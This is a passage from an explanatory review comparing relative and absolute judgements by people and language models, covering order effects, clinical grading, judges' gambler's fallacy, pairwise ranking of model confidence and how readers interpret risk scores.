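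In 2007 Brown, Marley and Lacouture objected that the model could reproduce people's greater accuracy after a large jump between items only by getting other effects wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model predicts this effect when researchers fit it to individual trials, although it underestimates the size of the improvement. A later paper, *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, presents two experiments as evidence that people do not identify items by comparing each with the one before. A rival theory is that people compare each item with examples stored in long-term memory.

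Order effects are much better established than any explanation of them. Stewart and colleagues knew of no identification experiment that had failed to find strong order effects. They also found strong effects in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*, where participants only had to sort items into categories. An expert who rates cases one at a time may therefore still be comparing each case with what came just before it.

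### Ratings of employees

Personnel research provides a more practical test, because researchers can check managers' ratings against measures of what employees achieved. Heneman combined 23 such studies in a 1986 meta-analysis. After corrections for statistical distortions such as measurement error, ratings correlated with results at 0.66 (about 44% of the variance) when managers compared employees with each other, and at 0.21 (about 4%) when they rated them on an absolute scale. The gap is large, but it comes mostly from comparing different studies, which also differed in their jobs, managers and measures. Rating format and the way researchers combined the ratings did not explain all the variation in the findings.

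*Is It All Relative?* (Goffin and Olson, 2011) reviews research on personality, social attitudes and work. Researchers in these fields used absolute ratings almost exclusively, but Goffin and Olson found that comparative ratings were more valid in studies that tested both. They say that people "may often" rate themselves and others more accurately by comparing. They count comparisons with a group as well as with another individual as comparative, so some of their evidence is closer to a reference-group score than to a batch rank.

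One possible reason relative ratings are better is that comparing makes people think harder. Carver, Goffin and Factor (2019), in *Relative and Absolute Self-Ratings of Work Performance*, asked people how they had arrived at ratings of their own work. For relative ratings, they evaluated their performance and then compared it with a reference group, while for absolute ratings they only evaluated it. If this is why relative ratings are better, a reviewer who merely reads a machine's ranking may not get the benefit, because the machine has done the comparison.

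Another explanation is that people use the same scale differently. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) uses the word "noise" for unwanted differences between judgements of the same case, as when two doctors diagnose identical patients differently. Sibony argues in McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that replacing an absolute scale with a relative one can remove much of this noise. Two managers may disagree about what "outstanding" means, but they will probably agree on which of two employees has better relationship skills if they both know them.

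Sibony estimates that about a quarter of a performance rating reflects actual performance. He divides the rest into the rater's general generosity, the rater's mood on the day and the rater's particular reaction to each employee. Comparing employees removes the effect of generosity, and also that of mood if the rater compares them in one sitting. It can't remove the effect of the particular reactions, which correspond to the case-specific errors in the table above.

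This argument applies less to an AI assistant than to a group of managers. Sibony notes that an algorithm gives the same judgements every time unless somebody changes it, so a single fixed model has no differences between lenient and strict raters to correct. The argument is more useful for deciding how human experts should label the model's training cases.

Better absolute scales can also reduce noise. In Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade's *Assessing punitive damages with notes on cognition and valuation in law*, people judging personal injury cases largely agreed when they rated outrageousness and appropriate punishment from 0 to 6, but their judgements became erratic when they had to convert them into dollars. *Noisy Law* (Sunstein, 2025) attributes this kind of noise to scales with no upper limit and no "modulus", a reference value that fixes what the points on the scale mean. A probability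 is bounded and has a meaning that people can check against outcomes. Evidence that managers disagree about what "outstanding" means therefore doesn't automatically count against reports such as "12% likely to be positive".

### Doctors examining premature babies' eyes

The closest of these experiments to case review concerns retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the blood vessels in the retina that can blind premature babies. Doctors look for "plus disease", abnormally wide and twisted vessels at the back of the eye, which is an important sign that a baby needs treatment. Eyes with milder abnormalities have "pre-plus" disease.

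Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, assembled sets of 34 and 100 images from routine screening in neonatal intensive care units. They recruited six experts, each with at least ten years of clinical experience of the disease and five publications on it, and five other graders, three of whom were physicians. The graders classified images as normal, pre-plus or plus, and also chose the more severe image from pairs.

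The researchers turned the choices into rankings with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players. An image gains points when a grader judges it more severe than another, and gains more if the other had a high rating. Graders don't need to compare every possible pair, which is useful because 34 images form 561 pairs and 100 images form 4,950.

| Measure | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
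| Experts' agreement on categories, 34 images (weighted κ) | 0.27 | 0.06–0.63 |
| Correlation between experts' comparison rankings, 34 images | 0.84 | 0.74–0.93 |
| Correlation between graders' comparison rankings, 100 images | 0.97 | 0.95–0.98 |

Kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Weighted kappa penalises a disagreement between "normal" and "plus" more heavily than one between neighbouring categories. The experts therefore agreed poorly on the diagnosis but well on the order of severity.

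Part of the gap between the two figures, however, arises because they are different statistics. Suppose two doctors agree exactly on the order of severity of ten images, but one diagnoses plus disease in the worst six and the other in the worst three. Their rankings correlate perfectly, but they agree on only seven of the ten diagnoses. Chance would give them 4.6 agreements on average, so κ is (0.70 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) = 0.44. They would get this result even if neither had ever compared two images side by side.

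Something like this seems to have happened with the real doctors. A companion paper in the same issue, also titled *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity* (2016), attributes their disagreement to different cut points for how much abnormality counts as pre-plus or plus. Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues also ranked the images by their average classification, and this ranking correlated at 0.92 with the one from pairwise comparisons. So averaging the separate diagnoses recovered most of the order. Comparison may still have helped individual doctors, since three categories leave many images tied.

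The experts' cut points also seem to have moved over time. A later study with the same main title, *Plus disease in retinopathy of prematurity*, compared two groups of experts about a decade apart. The groups' severity rankings correlated at 0.94, but the later group diagnosed pre-plus and plus disease at earlier stages. Prediction models often deteriorate in a similar way, in that their ranking of cases stays stable while the overall level of their predictions drifts.

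All these figures measure agreement, and doctors can agree and still be wrong. A shared ranking also doesn't settle which babies to treat, because the doctors would still need a cut point, and they disagreed about where to put it. A severity score can at least make that disagreement visible. Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues used image-analysis software to produce a continuous severity score, which correlated at 0.86 with the experts' ranking. They suggest that such a score could improve agreement. A hospital could then set one cut point on the score for all its doctors, which it could not do with a ranking of today's babies.

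### The influence of the preceding case

Unintended comparison can also do harm. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, studied three groups of professionals who make many similar decisions in a row. In each group, a positive decision made the next one less likely to be positive. Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?* gives the samples and effect sizes.

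| Decision-makers | Sample | Fall in the chance of a positive decision after another positive |
|---|---|---|
| US asylum judges | 150,357 decisions by 357 judges | about 1 percentage point, among judges with moderate approval rates |
| Indian loan officers | 188 officers reviewing real applications in an experiment | 8 percentage points, when officers earned money for every approval |
| Baseball umpires | 1.5 million pitches | 1.5 percentage points |

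The asylum courts assign cases to judges at random, and each judge hears them in the order they arrive. In the loan experiment, Cole, Kanz and Klapper randomised the order of the files, and Chen and colleagues adjusted for the true location of each pitch. The merits of the previous case should therefore not have affected the next decision. Among the asylum judges, the gap grew to 5.5 percentage points between decisions after two approvals and decisions after two refusals.

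In a 2014 draft, Chen and colleagues convert these effects into the share of decisions reversed. If d is the fall in the chance of a positive decision and a is the overall share of positive decisions, the share reversed is 2 × d × a × (1 − a). An 8-percentage-point fall among officers who approve half of all applications would reverse 4% of their decisions.

Chen and colleagues mainly blame the gambler's fallacy, the mistaken belief that a run of similar outcomes makes a different one more likely. The other possible explanation is a contrast effect, in which an average applicant looks weak after an excellent one. If contrast were responsible, an especially strong approved case should have hurt the next applicant more than a borderline one. The researchers report no such pattern among judges or loan officers in the draft, although they write in the 2016 version that they cannot completely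 rule out contrast.

This bias ran in the opposite direction from that in the tone experiments, where answers leaned towards the preceding item, so reviewers have no general rule for correcting the influence of the last case. The effect was smaller when loan officers were paid for accuracy or spent longer on an application, which suggests that more careful work helps. It was more than twice as large for pitches close to the edge of the strike zone.

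An AI-sorted worklist would change the situation, because its cases are not in random order. If the most worrying cases come first, a positive near the top is a good reason to expect another. A reviewer who feels that a negative must be due would then be making a worse mistake than with a randomly ordered list. This is a prediction from the theory, since Chen and colleagues did not study sorted cases.

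### Joint and separate evaluation

People's preferences can also reverse depending on whether they see two options together or separately. In a 1996 experiment, the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered an average of $24 for the neat one and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered an average of $19 for the neat one and $27 for the torn one.

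Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see how many another one has, but anyone can see that a cover is torn. The same could be true of risk figures. The clinicians mentioned earlier might not know whether a patient's dropout probability was high until they saw other patients' figures.

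In the dictionary experiment, comparison arguably improved the judgement, because the entries matter more than the cover. But comparison can also mislead. Hsee and Zhang argued in 2004 that people who compare options side by side overestimate how much a difference in quantity will matter when they later experience only one of them. They called this "distinction bias". On the quiet Tuesday described earlier, the first case has a probability of 0.06 and the third has a probability of 0.02. The threefold difference looks striking in a ranked list, but both probabilities are low, and a reviewer who saw the two cases on separate days might reasonably treat them alike.

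### Neglect of the reference group

Comparing a case with a whole group is harder than comparing it with one other case, because the reviewer has to know what the group is like. People often give the group too little weight. *When good = better than average* (Moore, 2007) describes an experiment in which students took a trivia quiz and rated how well they had done relative to others. Students who took an easy quiz, with an average score of 87%, tended to expect an above-average result, while those who took a hard one, with an average of 15%, tended to expect a below-average result, even though each quiz was equally hard for everyone who took it.

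In a sound comparison, a student's own score and the others' scores should have equal and opposite weights. A statistical analysis of the answers gave weights of 0.45 for the student's own score and −0.29 for the others'. Moore warns that this kind of analysis can exaggerate how much students neglect the others' scores. If all the students estimated the group's average correctly, their estimates would be identical and could not predict any differences in their answers, even if each student had used them carefully.

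Moore attributes the bias to people confusing doing well with doing better than others, especially when the answer scale is vague. He tested this in four experiments. In three of them, participants compared other people instead of themselves and had full information about everyone's performance, so neither self-centredness nor ignorance could explain the bias. In all four, the bias was stronger on subjective scales, such as one from "well below average" to "well above average", than on questions with a correct answer, such as the percentage of people who had scored lower.

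A reviewer who is asked whether a referral is "worse than average" could make the same mistake by saying yes because it describes something terrible, even in an office where most referrals do. Asking what percentage of past referrals were less serious should reduce the error. An assistant that reports a percentile gives the reviewer this figure, but the reviewer must still work out what it implies for the decision. Moore traces the confusion to a similar step, when people turn what they know into an answer on a vague scale, so a verbal label such as "high risk" could reintroduce the error.

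## Experiments on whether language models compare better than they rate

Sorting a language model's probabilities already ranks the cases, so asking the model to compare cases directly is worthwhile only if the comparisons produce a better ranking. The experiments on this question measured the models' accuracy without human reviewers, so they are evidence about the quality of an assistant's report, not about how people rely on it.

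### Relative confidence estimation

The simplest way to find out how sure a language model is of an answer is to ask it for a number, but the numbers are often too coarse to sort. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, cite an earlier study in which GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of all questions across 12 datasets. Their alternative, relative confidence estimation, has four steps:

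1. The model answers every question.
2. A program pairs each question with others chosen at random, up to 15 for each question.
3. For each pair, the model sees both questions with its own answers and picks the one it is more confident of having answered correctly.
4. A rank-aggregation method turns all the choices into one score per question.

The last step is needed because the choices cover only some of the pairs and sometimes contradict each other. Shrivastava and colleagues tried three methods. Elo, the chess method that Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues used to rank retinal images, starts every question at 1,000 points and works through the choices one at a time. If questions A and B have S_A and S_B points, the expected chance that the model picks A is

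P(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A)/K)).

The winner gains K × (1 − its expected chance of winning) points, and the loser drops by the same amount. (One equation in the paper swaps S_A and S_B, but the paper's algorithm uses the order given here.) With the paper's default K of 400, two questions with 1,000 points each move to 1,200 and 800 after one comparison. If the question with 1,200 points is then compared with one that has 1,000, its expected chance of winning is 76%, so it gains 96 points if it wins and drops 304 if it loses.

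Elo scores depend on the order in which the program processes the choices, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes. TrueSkill, a method for ranking players of competitive games, keeps a bell curve for each question instead of a single number, and the curve narrows with more comparisons. Bradley–Terry fits all the choices at once. It gives each question a positive score s, and the chance that the model picks A over B is s_A / (s_A + s_B).

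Suppose three cases have Bradley–Terry scores of 4, 2 and 1. The first should beat the second 67% of the time (4/6) and the third 80% of the time (4/5), and the second should beat the third 67% of the time (2/3). Scores of 40, 20 and 10 give the same chances. So no number of comparisons can show whether the cases are all dangerous or all harmless.

Shrivastava and colleagues rescale the final scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The rescaled scores look like probabilities but aren't. In the example with two ten-case batches, the top case would score 1 on both days, although its probability was 0.60 on Monday and 0.06 on Tuesday.

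The missing level has to come from cases with known outcomes. An agency could have the model compare each new case with a fixed set of past cases, then check how often past cases with similar scores turned out positive. Because the comparison set would stay the same, each new case would also get a reference-group score instead of a batch rank.

### Results on exam questions

Shrivastava and colleagues tested five models, all now superseded, on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions in subjects such as medicine, law and physics. They used 250 questions from each set and compared their method with two kinds of rating. In direct rating, the model gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. In self-consistency, the model does this 15 times with some randomness, and a formula combines the results into one answer and one confidence.

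The main measure was selective accuracy, which is accuracy on only the questions where the model was most confident, averaged over every possible share of questions kept. Comparison raised it by an average of 3.5 percentage points over direct rating and 1.7 points over self-consistency. Those figures use whichever aggregation method did best for each model. The table uses TrueSkill throughout, which was never more than 0.1 points behind the best. It also gives the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

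| Model | Selective accuracy: direct | Self-consistency | Comparison | AUC: direct | Self-consistency | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 78.2% | 81.3% | 82.3% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.7% | 81.1% | 81.8% | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% | 85.4% | 87.1% | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

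Comparison clearly beat a single direct rating, but its advantage over repeated ratings (self-consistency) came mostly from Llama. Without Llama, the average gain in selective accuracy falls from 1.7 points to 0.9, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's selective accuracy was very slightly higher with self-consistency. Self-consistency also had a higher AUC for three of the five models. The two measures can disagree because selective accuracy also depends on how many answers are right, and self-consistency can change the answers as well as the confidence.

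Medicine and law are the subjects closest to case review, and they gave different results. On medical exam questions, comparison had the highest selective accuracy for two models and self-consistency for three. On professional law, comparison had the highest selective accuracy or tied for it in all five models, when each model's best aggregation method was used.

Two variations with GPT-4o help explain the gains. Asking the model to reason before choosing lowered its selective accuracy from 87.2% to 86.8% and sometimes led it to invent evidence. Hiding the model's answers and asking it which question was harder lowered selective accuracy to 81.9%, below the 84.0% for direct rating. So the method works best when the model can inspect its own answers.

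A reviewer usually wants to know which case is more likely to be positive, which is different from how confident the model is in its answers. The prompt would have to ask that question directly, and the exam results don't show how well models answer it.

### Stated confidence in newer models

No published study appears to have repeated this test on the leading models of 2026. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) used the same method to study overconfidence in models that write code, but asked about every pair of questions instead of a random sample of pairs. The original reason for using comparisons was that models gave such poor ratings, and there is more evidence on whether newer models still do.

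Language models' confidence ratings have become finer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the ordinary chat models. Even those reasoning models, which included GPT-o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, are no longer current.

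The quality of a model's stated probabilities depends on its size as well as its age. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured this quality with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower scores are better. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation, scored 0.367, the worst in the study. An agency that chooses a cheap model to screen thousands of cases may therefore get much worse probabilities than it would from a leading model.

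A good average can also hide large errors at particular confidence levels. On the proof tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), stated confidence differed from accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points on average for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the worst confidence band, the gap was 50 points for GPT-5.2, 75 for Gemini 3.1 and 22 for Opus 4.5.

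The same confidence figure can also mean different things from different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a quiz on reading charts, with 34 questions in three versions each. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6-sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of only 89%. A team that switched models without checking the new one against known outcomes could easily misread its confidence figures.

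The clearest example of inaccurate probabilities that still rank problems usefully comes from mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and state its probability of success for each. They removed problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, and the model spent about three weeks trying to solve the remaining 87.

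| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The model predicted that it would solve about 54 problems, but it solved nine. Its probabilities still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUC of 0.71, and the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75% included four of the nine successes. With so few successes, several of them on closely related problems, the AUC could easily have been higher or lower. The model gave each problem its own probability, so the ranking came from sorting absolute reports. Someone with enough past results could correct the probabilities without changing the order.

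Sorting doesn't always work this well. In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), two small models answered questions about medical images, and their stated confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones when a question needed several steps of clinical reasoning. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025) studied a task closer to case review, in which models read abstracts and decided which papers belonged in a literature review. Stated confidence did not reliably indicate whether a decision was correct, and models that found nearly all the relevant papers were often among the worst calibrated. Having a second model criticise the first improved calibration considerably.

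A program can also get a probability without asking for one, by reading the probabilities that a language model assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) reports that in preliminary tests these probabilities were consistently better calibrated than stated ones, although earlier studies had conflicting results about which is better. Users can't access these probabilities in some commercial models.

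*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) reports that small Llama models did better when they saw a statement and its opposite together and chose between them than when they judged each alone or stated a confidence. Because the comparison was within one item, an assistant could use it to judge a single case without reference to the rest of the batch.

### Sorting patients' messages

The most relevant test for case review is Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues' *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), on patients' online messages to their doctors. In one condition, a model assigned each message to one of six urgency levels. In the other, it picked the more urgent message from every pair in an inbox of about 30, and a program sorted the messages by how often each was picked.

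Gatto and colleagues scored each ordering by how well it put urgent messages in the first ten places and kept them out of the last ten. A random ordering scores 0 on average, and higher scores are better. Each cell below gives the score for rating, followed by the score for comparison.

| Model | Posts from a medical forum | Messages written for the study | Messages from a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
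| MedGemma 27B | 0.49 / 0.38 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 0.64 / 0.70 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.50 / 0.62 | 0.62 / 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.40 / 0.44 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.48 / 0.59 |
| MedGemma 27B, trained for the task | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.27 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.75 |
| Qwen3 32B, trained for the task | 0.50 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.73 | not tested |

Without special training, comparison did better than rating in six of the nine tests, which is weak evidence because each source supplied only one inbox. With training, it did better in four of five, sometimes by a wide margin.

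Part of this advantage may come from the rating scale. It had only six levels, so many of the 30 messages tied, and the program ordered tied messages at random. A rating from 0 to 100 might have separated them, but the study didn't try one. Comparison also used far more computation, since 30 messages make 435 pairs and the models judged each pair in both orders.

Comparison was least reliable between similar cases. On the messages written for the study, MedGemma without special training chose correctly in 95% of pairs at least four urgency levels apart, but in 63% of pairs less than two levels apart. For the forum and hospital messages, another language model assigned urgency levels based on the clinicians' replies, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the labels. For the messages written for the study, clinicians compared the pairs themselves.

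### Order and surface features

Much of the remaining evidence comes from language models that evaluate other models' writing. Researchers ask these judges to score one response at a time, choose between two, or order a longer list. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), judges tend to agree with human opinion more when they choose between two responses than when they score one, because they can compare the responses with each other. Ordering a list gives the judge the most context, but it is harder, and the position of each item affects the result more.

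Order matters even with two items, because some models tend to choose the first and others the second. Gatto and colleagues suspect that this is one reason Qwen3 32B became worse at comparing forum posts when it reasoned before answering, falling from 77% correct to 65%. The usual remedy is to show each pair in both orders and combine the results, which doubles the number of comparisons to run.

Comparisons are also more sensitive to style than ratings. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two responses a judge chose, then had another model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its content. This reversed about 35% of the choices when judges compared the responses directly, but about 9% when they scored each from 1 to 7. Tripathi and colleagues used four open models and left out GPT models,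 partly because of their strong position bias.

A coarse scale may resist such changes partly because small differences don't move a response to the next point, which is an advantage when the differences are irrelevant. Tripathi and colleagues also gave judges pairs of responses that followed their instructions equally well. Judges gave both responses the same score in 85% to 93% of the pairs when scoring them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% when comparing them directly, although the prompt allowed ties.

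*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found much the same with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. The models' average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, and when they had to choose a winner, they often picked a different one when asked again.

Most batches in case review contain many cases that are about equally harmless, such as the five tied cases at the bottom of Monday's list. Direct comparison would put those five in some order, and might rank an assertively written referral above an equally serious one in plain language. These experiments did not test referrals, but the risk is greatest for documents whose authors have an interest in how urgent they sound. However, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that text designed to fool a judge succeeds more easily against separate scores than against direct comparisons.

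In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) also favour single scores for some purposes. They ranked language-processing systems instead of cases, and found that single scores gave more reliable overall rankings. But single scores could underrate a strong system that made rare, serious errors, and comparisons were better for identifying good systems among those with low scores.

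### Circular preferences

A model that compares cases two at a time can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A, which can't happen when cases are sorted by individual ratings. No ranking can agree with all three choices, so the aggregation method has to override at least one.

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) looked for such circles in two kinds of real case. Three small models judged which of two households seeking homelessness services was more vulnerable, and which of two emergency patients should be seen first. The standard measure is the coefficient of consistency, ζ = 1 − (circular triples) / (the largest possible number of circular triples). A perfectly consistent judge scores 1, and the models scored between 0.79 and 0.93. In these large sets, that means roughly 2% to 5% of all triples were circular, compared with 25% for random choices.

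Pokharel and colleagues also ran the whole procedure twice and checked how closely the two rankings agreed. The table shows their results for 698 families, converted to percentages.

| Model | Triples that were circular | Pairs that changed order between runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.4% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.2% | 3.5% |

Qwen contradicted itself most often but produced the most stable ranking, while Llama contradicted itself least often and produced the least stable one. An agency that checked only one of these properties could choose a model that does badly on the other. Neither property shows that a ranking is right, because a model can be consistently biased.

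The circles also suggest that the models made errors even when the cases were far apart. If they went wrong only between similar cases, the share of circular triples should fall towards zero as the set grows, because most triples in a large set contain cases that are far apart. In the experiments, the share stayed about the same. Some outputs gave one case as the formal answer but supported the other in the explanation, so the researchers used a second model to extract the final decision.

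A longer list can also create inconsistencies. Tripathi and colleagues showed Llama models three responses, then replaced one of them. This reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and on where the replacement appeared. An assistant that ranks a whole batch at once could therefore swap two referrals because an unrelated third one arrived.

### The number of comparisons

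The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of cases. Thirty cases make 435 pairs, 250 make 31,125, and the 698 families make 243,253. Pokharel and colleagues used a random 40% of the pairs for each full ranking, which still meant about 97,000 comparisons for the families.

Much smaller samples can also improve on ratings. Shrivastava and colleagues tested comparison against self-consistency, using the same number of model calls per question for both. With five calls, comparison raised GPT-4o's selective accuracy by 0.9 points more than self-consistency did, and with ten calls the difference was 1.8 points. Going from ten to fifteen calls did not increase comparison's advantage for GPT-4o, but increased it from 3.2 to 4.9 points for Llama.

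The choice of aggregation method matters little by comparison. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes earlier work in which counting wins was almost as good as Bradley–Terry when every pair was available, but Bradley–Terry had a small but consistent advantage when some pairs were missing. Pokharel and colleagues likewise found almost no difference between three methods in simulations. They recommend first comparing every pair in a sample of about 30 cases. More comparisons won't make the judgements consistent if the choices in this sample are often circular, but they should help if the choices are consistent and the full ranking still changes from run to run.

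Comparisons can also be limited to the cases where order matters. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes using them to find conference papers near the line between acceptance and rejection, so that the few extra reviewers can concentrate on those papers. Search engines often do something similar, making a rough list with a method that needs little computation and reordering a small part of it with one that needs more. In case review, an assistant could rate 250 cases singly and then compare only the 30 closest to the limit of review capacity, which would take 435 pairwise comparisons instead of the 31,125 needed for all 250. This works only if the first ratings are good enough to keep serious cases from falling far below the limit.

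## Experiments on how people read and rely on each kind of report

Reviewers have to interpret an assistant's ranking or probabilities, however it produced them. Researchers in criminal justice and mental health have tested how jurors, clinicians and patients read risk scores, mostly from tools that don't use AI. Computer scientists have tested how people respond to an AI's advice, usually about one case at a time.

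### One risk score in three formats

A 2014 experiment by Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues, summarised in Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk*, came closest to directly comparing absolute and relative reports. The researchers asked 211 people reporting for jury duty to read about a sex offender and his score, either low or high, on the Static-99R, a ten-item scale that predicts sexual reoffending. Each person saw the score in only one format.

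| Format | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Category | "Low" risk | "High" risk |
| Ratio to the typical sex offender's reoffending rate | three-quarters | 2.91 times |
| Share of men with this score who had a new arrest for a sexual offence within five years | 9.4% | 31.2% |

Only the category led people to rate the high scorer as significantly riskier than the low scorer. The ratio made a small difference to their ratings, and the reoffending rate made almost none.

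The ratio failed most clearly for the low scorer. Almost 80% of the people who read that his rate was about three-quarters of the typical offender's said he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend. Varela and colleagues suggest that some jurors may not understand ratios, and that some may see every sex offender as a high risk regardless of the report.

Strong prior beliefs probably influenced responses to all three formats, since 95% of the participants expected the man to commit another sexual offence within five years. Someone who expects that may find both 9.4% and 31.2% too low to take seriously. People who read about the low score also tended to call the result unimportant and hard to understand, especially when it was given as a category or a ratio. If reviewers treated an AI assistant's reassuring reports this way, they would under-rely on them.

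The two numerical formats implied slightly different gaps in risk. The ratios imply that the high scorer was 3.9 times as risky as the low scorer (2.91 / 0.75), but the rates imply only 3.3 times (31.2 / 9.4), because the rates came from a research sample of unusually high-risk men. In ordinary samples the rates are 3.8% for the low scorer and 14.7% for the high scorer, so the high scorer is again 3.9 times as risky, but both rates are even lower. Varela and colleagues doubt that jurors would notice the difference.

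The category may have succeeded without giving people accurate beliefs. A label such as "high risk" adds an interpretation to the score, and Varela and colleagues warn that it can amount to recommending a course of action. In *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues (2019) tested 155 people who had served as jurors in criminal trials. Those who read only that a defendant was a "medium" risk, or only which interventions he needed, severely overestimated his likelihood of violence. Those who also saw an absolute reoffending rate gave lower, more realistic estimates, but the groups did not differ in the sentences they chose or in their willingness to release him.

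*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reports a similar gap in its reanalysis of an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants' stated probabilities did not consistently match their yes-or-no decisions, and they performed better at stating probabilities than at deciding when both tasks were scored on the same payoff scale. Experiments that measure only how risky a case seems may therefore be of little help in predicting what a reviewer would do with the case.

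### Clinicians comparing two patients

Absolute reports did better in an earlier experiment that measured decisions. Hilton, Harris and colleagues (2005), in *Communicating Violence Risk Information to Forensic Decisionmakers*, asked 60 experienced forensic clinicians to decide how much security two patients needed. One patient had a relatively high risk of violence and the other a relatively low one, so the first needed more security. The clinicians distinguished most clearly between the patients when the file included a summary statement of the probability of violence. Without that kind of information, they tended to be cautious, and some declined to decide.

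This seems to conflict with the jury experiment, where reoffending rates had almost no effect. Clinicians may be more used to such figures than jurors are. Or the results may differ because each clinician saw both patients, while each juror saw one offender. A probability may be hard to evaluate without another to compare it with, like the number of entries in Hsee's second-hand dictionaries. The two experiments differed in too many ways to show which explanation is right. If the second is right, absolute reports should work better in case review than the jury experiment suggests, because reviewers see many cases and can learn what counts as a high figure.

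Graphs have had less effect. In *Using Graphs to Improve Violence Risk Communication* (Hilton, Frank and colleagues, 2017), 442 students recommended security levels for two offenders who were one risk category apart. Of four graphs, a bar chart of the probability produced the clearest distinction between the offenders among students who were less comfortable with numbers. The same chart had no overall effect on 54 forensic clinicians. The more experienced clinicians responded to the difference in risk only when they had the chart, but this result comes from one part of a small sample and needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

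### Percentages and frequencies

The wording of an absolute report can change how alarming it sounds. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, had forensic psychologists and psychiatrists read summaries of real psychiatric patients and judge how likely each was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. They judged a patient to be much more dangerous when the risk was given as "2 out of 10" than when it was given as "20%". Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the more frightening images that frequencies call to mind. Changing "12%" to "12 out of 100" could therefore lead reviewers to send more cases forward, even though the assistant's assessment was the same.

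The experts also gave lower probabilities when the answer scale offered finer distinctions among small probabilities. Asking for frequencies instead did not remove this effect, nor did teaching the experts how to make such judgements. Redesigning a form could therefore change the probabilities that experts supply as training labels for an assistant or as a check on its calibration.

### Percentiles mistaken for probabilities

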